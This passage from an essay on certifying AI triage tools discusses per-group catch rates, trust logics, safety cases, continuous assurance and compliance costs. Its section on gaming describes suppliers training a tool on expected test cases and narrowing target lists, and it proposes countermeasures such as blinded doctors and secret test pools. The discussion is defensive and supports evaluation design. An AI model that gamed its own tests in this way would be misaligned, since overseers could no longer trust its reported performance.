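The result depends heavily on which qualities the supplier records. Suppose 80% of urgent adults are under 75, and the tool catches 96% of them and 95% of the older ones. After an update, it catches 98% of the younger group and 88% of the older group, so the overall rate rises from 95.8% to 96.0%. The total change is 0.002 if the supplier records only the overall rate, but 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.09 if it records a separate rate for each age group. With ε set at 0.05, only a supplier that records both groups has to warn the nurses about older patients.

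Even detailed rates can stay the same when a new version classifies individual patients differently. If the old and new versions each miss 50 of the same 1,000 urgent patients, with no patient missed by both, the catch rate stays at 95% but 100 classifications change. The supplier should therefore also run both versions on the same patients and report how many classifications changed.

The paper imagines a doctor who, four days after the update, wrongly keeps a stroke patient for observation instead of sending them to a specialist centre. The supplier can prove that the tool stayed within its approved limits and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff, but neither can prove that the doctor knew about the change. The paper recommends a short notice on the triage screen (for instance, that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ) and a record that the hospital received it.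 For the triage tool, such a notice should also affect the eighth field, so that nurses resume re-examining the affected patients until there is new evidence about them.

### How to show that the tool meets the requirement

The fifth and sixth fields contain enough numbers for a computer to check the conclusion. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, built a logic for this purpose. Let *a* be the probability with which a program is supposed to give some output, and *f* the frequency with which it gives that output in *n* runs. The logic lets a verifier conclude that the result is trustworthy if

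|*a* − *f*| ≤ ε(*n*)

Here ε(*n*) is a margin that depends on the number of runs and is unrelated to the limit on updates. The verifier doesn't need to see inside the program, and the finished proof can serve as a certificate.

One of their examples is a die that should show a five one time in six. It shows five fives in ten rolls, and the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.19 to 0.81. One sixth is outside this interval, so the verifier does not trust the die. After twenty more rolls with three fives, the interval for all thirty rolls is 0.12 to 0.46, which includes one sixth, so the verifier trusts the die. Another example is closed-source software that shortlists job applicants. Three women on a shortlist of ten is an acceptable result if half the relevant population are women, but not if 70% are. Somebody has to choose the population before using the logic to judge the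 shortlist.

The rule needs two changes before a hospital could use it. It treats a program as trustworthy unless the evidence counts against it, so a tool that caught four of five urgent patients would pass as a 95% tool, because so small a test cannot rule that rate out. It would also fail a tool that caught 1,000 of 1,000, because that result is too good to fit a rate of 95%. For triage, the whole confidence interval should lie above the promised rate, so that the supplier has to prove its claim and isn't penalised for exceeding it.

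A tool can perform as promised without making patients any safer. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil address such gaps with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given place. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. For the hospital, the main claim might be that using the tool does not increase deaths among patients waiting for a doctor. The smaller claims would be that the tool performs as promised, that nurses act on its warnings, that a doctor is available, and that somebody notices when the tool gets worse.

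The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A hospital should therefore ask its verifier to look for flaws in the supplier's argument and confirm that each claim has a document attached.

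Safety cases and certificates go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an assumption fails. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes continuous assurance, in which software keeps comparing evidence from a running system with set thresholds. Its smallest unit of trustworthiness is a single verified claim, which passes or fails. It combines these results into a status for the system, the organisation and eventually a whole industry.

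Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks and found none that could support this from start to finish. NIST's framework and the European self-assessment list got the lowest score for auditing because neither has a method for turning measurements into a verdict. Lupo and colleagues' own framework reached the level they call "ready", but they designed the scale.

Checking a tool repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely than testing it once. If a weekly check wrongly fails a good tool 5% of the time, and the weeks are independent, the tool has about a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. A hospital that suspended the tool each time would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The requirement should therefore limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole year. Combining results across systems also loses information, because a hospital group with hundreds of systems could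 have a good overall status while one triage tool misses torn aortas.

### Qualities without a failure rate

One objection is that some of the most important qualities cannot have a failure rate. For example, it would be offensive to certify that a hospital humiliates fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Social well-being poses a different problem because it depends on many systems at once and no supplier controls it. Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that not all important claims can be verified, and that making verifiable claims is only part of developing AI in a trustworthy way.

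The objection is right about dignity, but it is compatible with rules that nobody may break. No test can prove that a tool never uses a patient's ability to pay, because it might do so in the next case. But an inspector can check the design to confirm that the tool never receives this information, directly or through something like a postcode. This rules out one way of disrespecting patients, though it doesn't prove that the hospital respects them.

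Other qualities are easier to measure than they look. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, lists ten "trust pillars", including redress, the chance to contest a decision, and a safe return to manual handling when a system fails. She points out that redress needs legal support and accountability needs organisational support, so engineers cannot provide them alone. A hospital can still measure how many complaints it answers on time.

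| Quality | What a verifier can check | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Misses and false alarms, with complete and incomplete records | Outcome |
| Fairness | The gap between groups on a chosen rate | Outcome, once somebody has chosen the rate |
| Human oversight | How many deliberately planted errors nurses correct in an exercise | Outcome |
| Redress | How many complaints the hospital answers in time | Outcome for speed, process for the quality of the answer |
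| Privacy | How many test attacks succeed, and who can open the records | Outcome and process |
| Dignity | Whether the design excludes forbidden information, and whether patients can ask for a person | Process and fixed prohibitions |
| Social well-being | Whether the hospital consulted people and published its reasons | Mostly process |

Where only the process can be checked, the certificate should describe the process. For example, it can state that the hospital consulted patients' groups, but a buyer should not take that as proof that the tool is good for society, which cannot be verified.

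### Gaming and cost

People also tend to game whatever a regulator measures. England once set a target for emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they came in. A triage supplier could press for a narrow list of time-critical conditions, or train its tool on the cases it expects in the test.

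Several fields make the requirement harder to game. The limit on false alarms stops a supplier from reducing misses by flagging everyone. Doctors who haven't seen the tool's output decide who was urgent, and the silent trial uses patients whom the supplier could not have known about. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be free to define their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. A supplier under pressure may still neglect qualities that nobody measures. But a vague requirement is even easier to game, because the supplier can wait for the results and then choose the measure on which its tool looks best.

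Cost is a more serious difficulty. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The upper figure works out to about €200 per customer for a supplier with 200 hospital customers, but about €20,000 per customer for a supplier with two. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the problem. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendments do simplify the obligations of smaller organisations.

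Simpler paperwork helps small suppliers, but the number of test cases cannot depend on company size, because a missed torn aorta is just as dangerous whoever made the tool. A small supplier could instead start with a weaker claim, which needs 59 urgent patients rather than 2,995, while nurses go on re-examining most patients. It could then use the results to support a stronger claim that lets nurses re-examine fewer patients. Hospitals that pool test cases to save money should keep the cases secret from all suppliers, which would also make the test harder to game.
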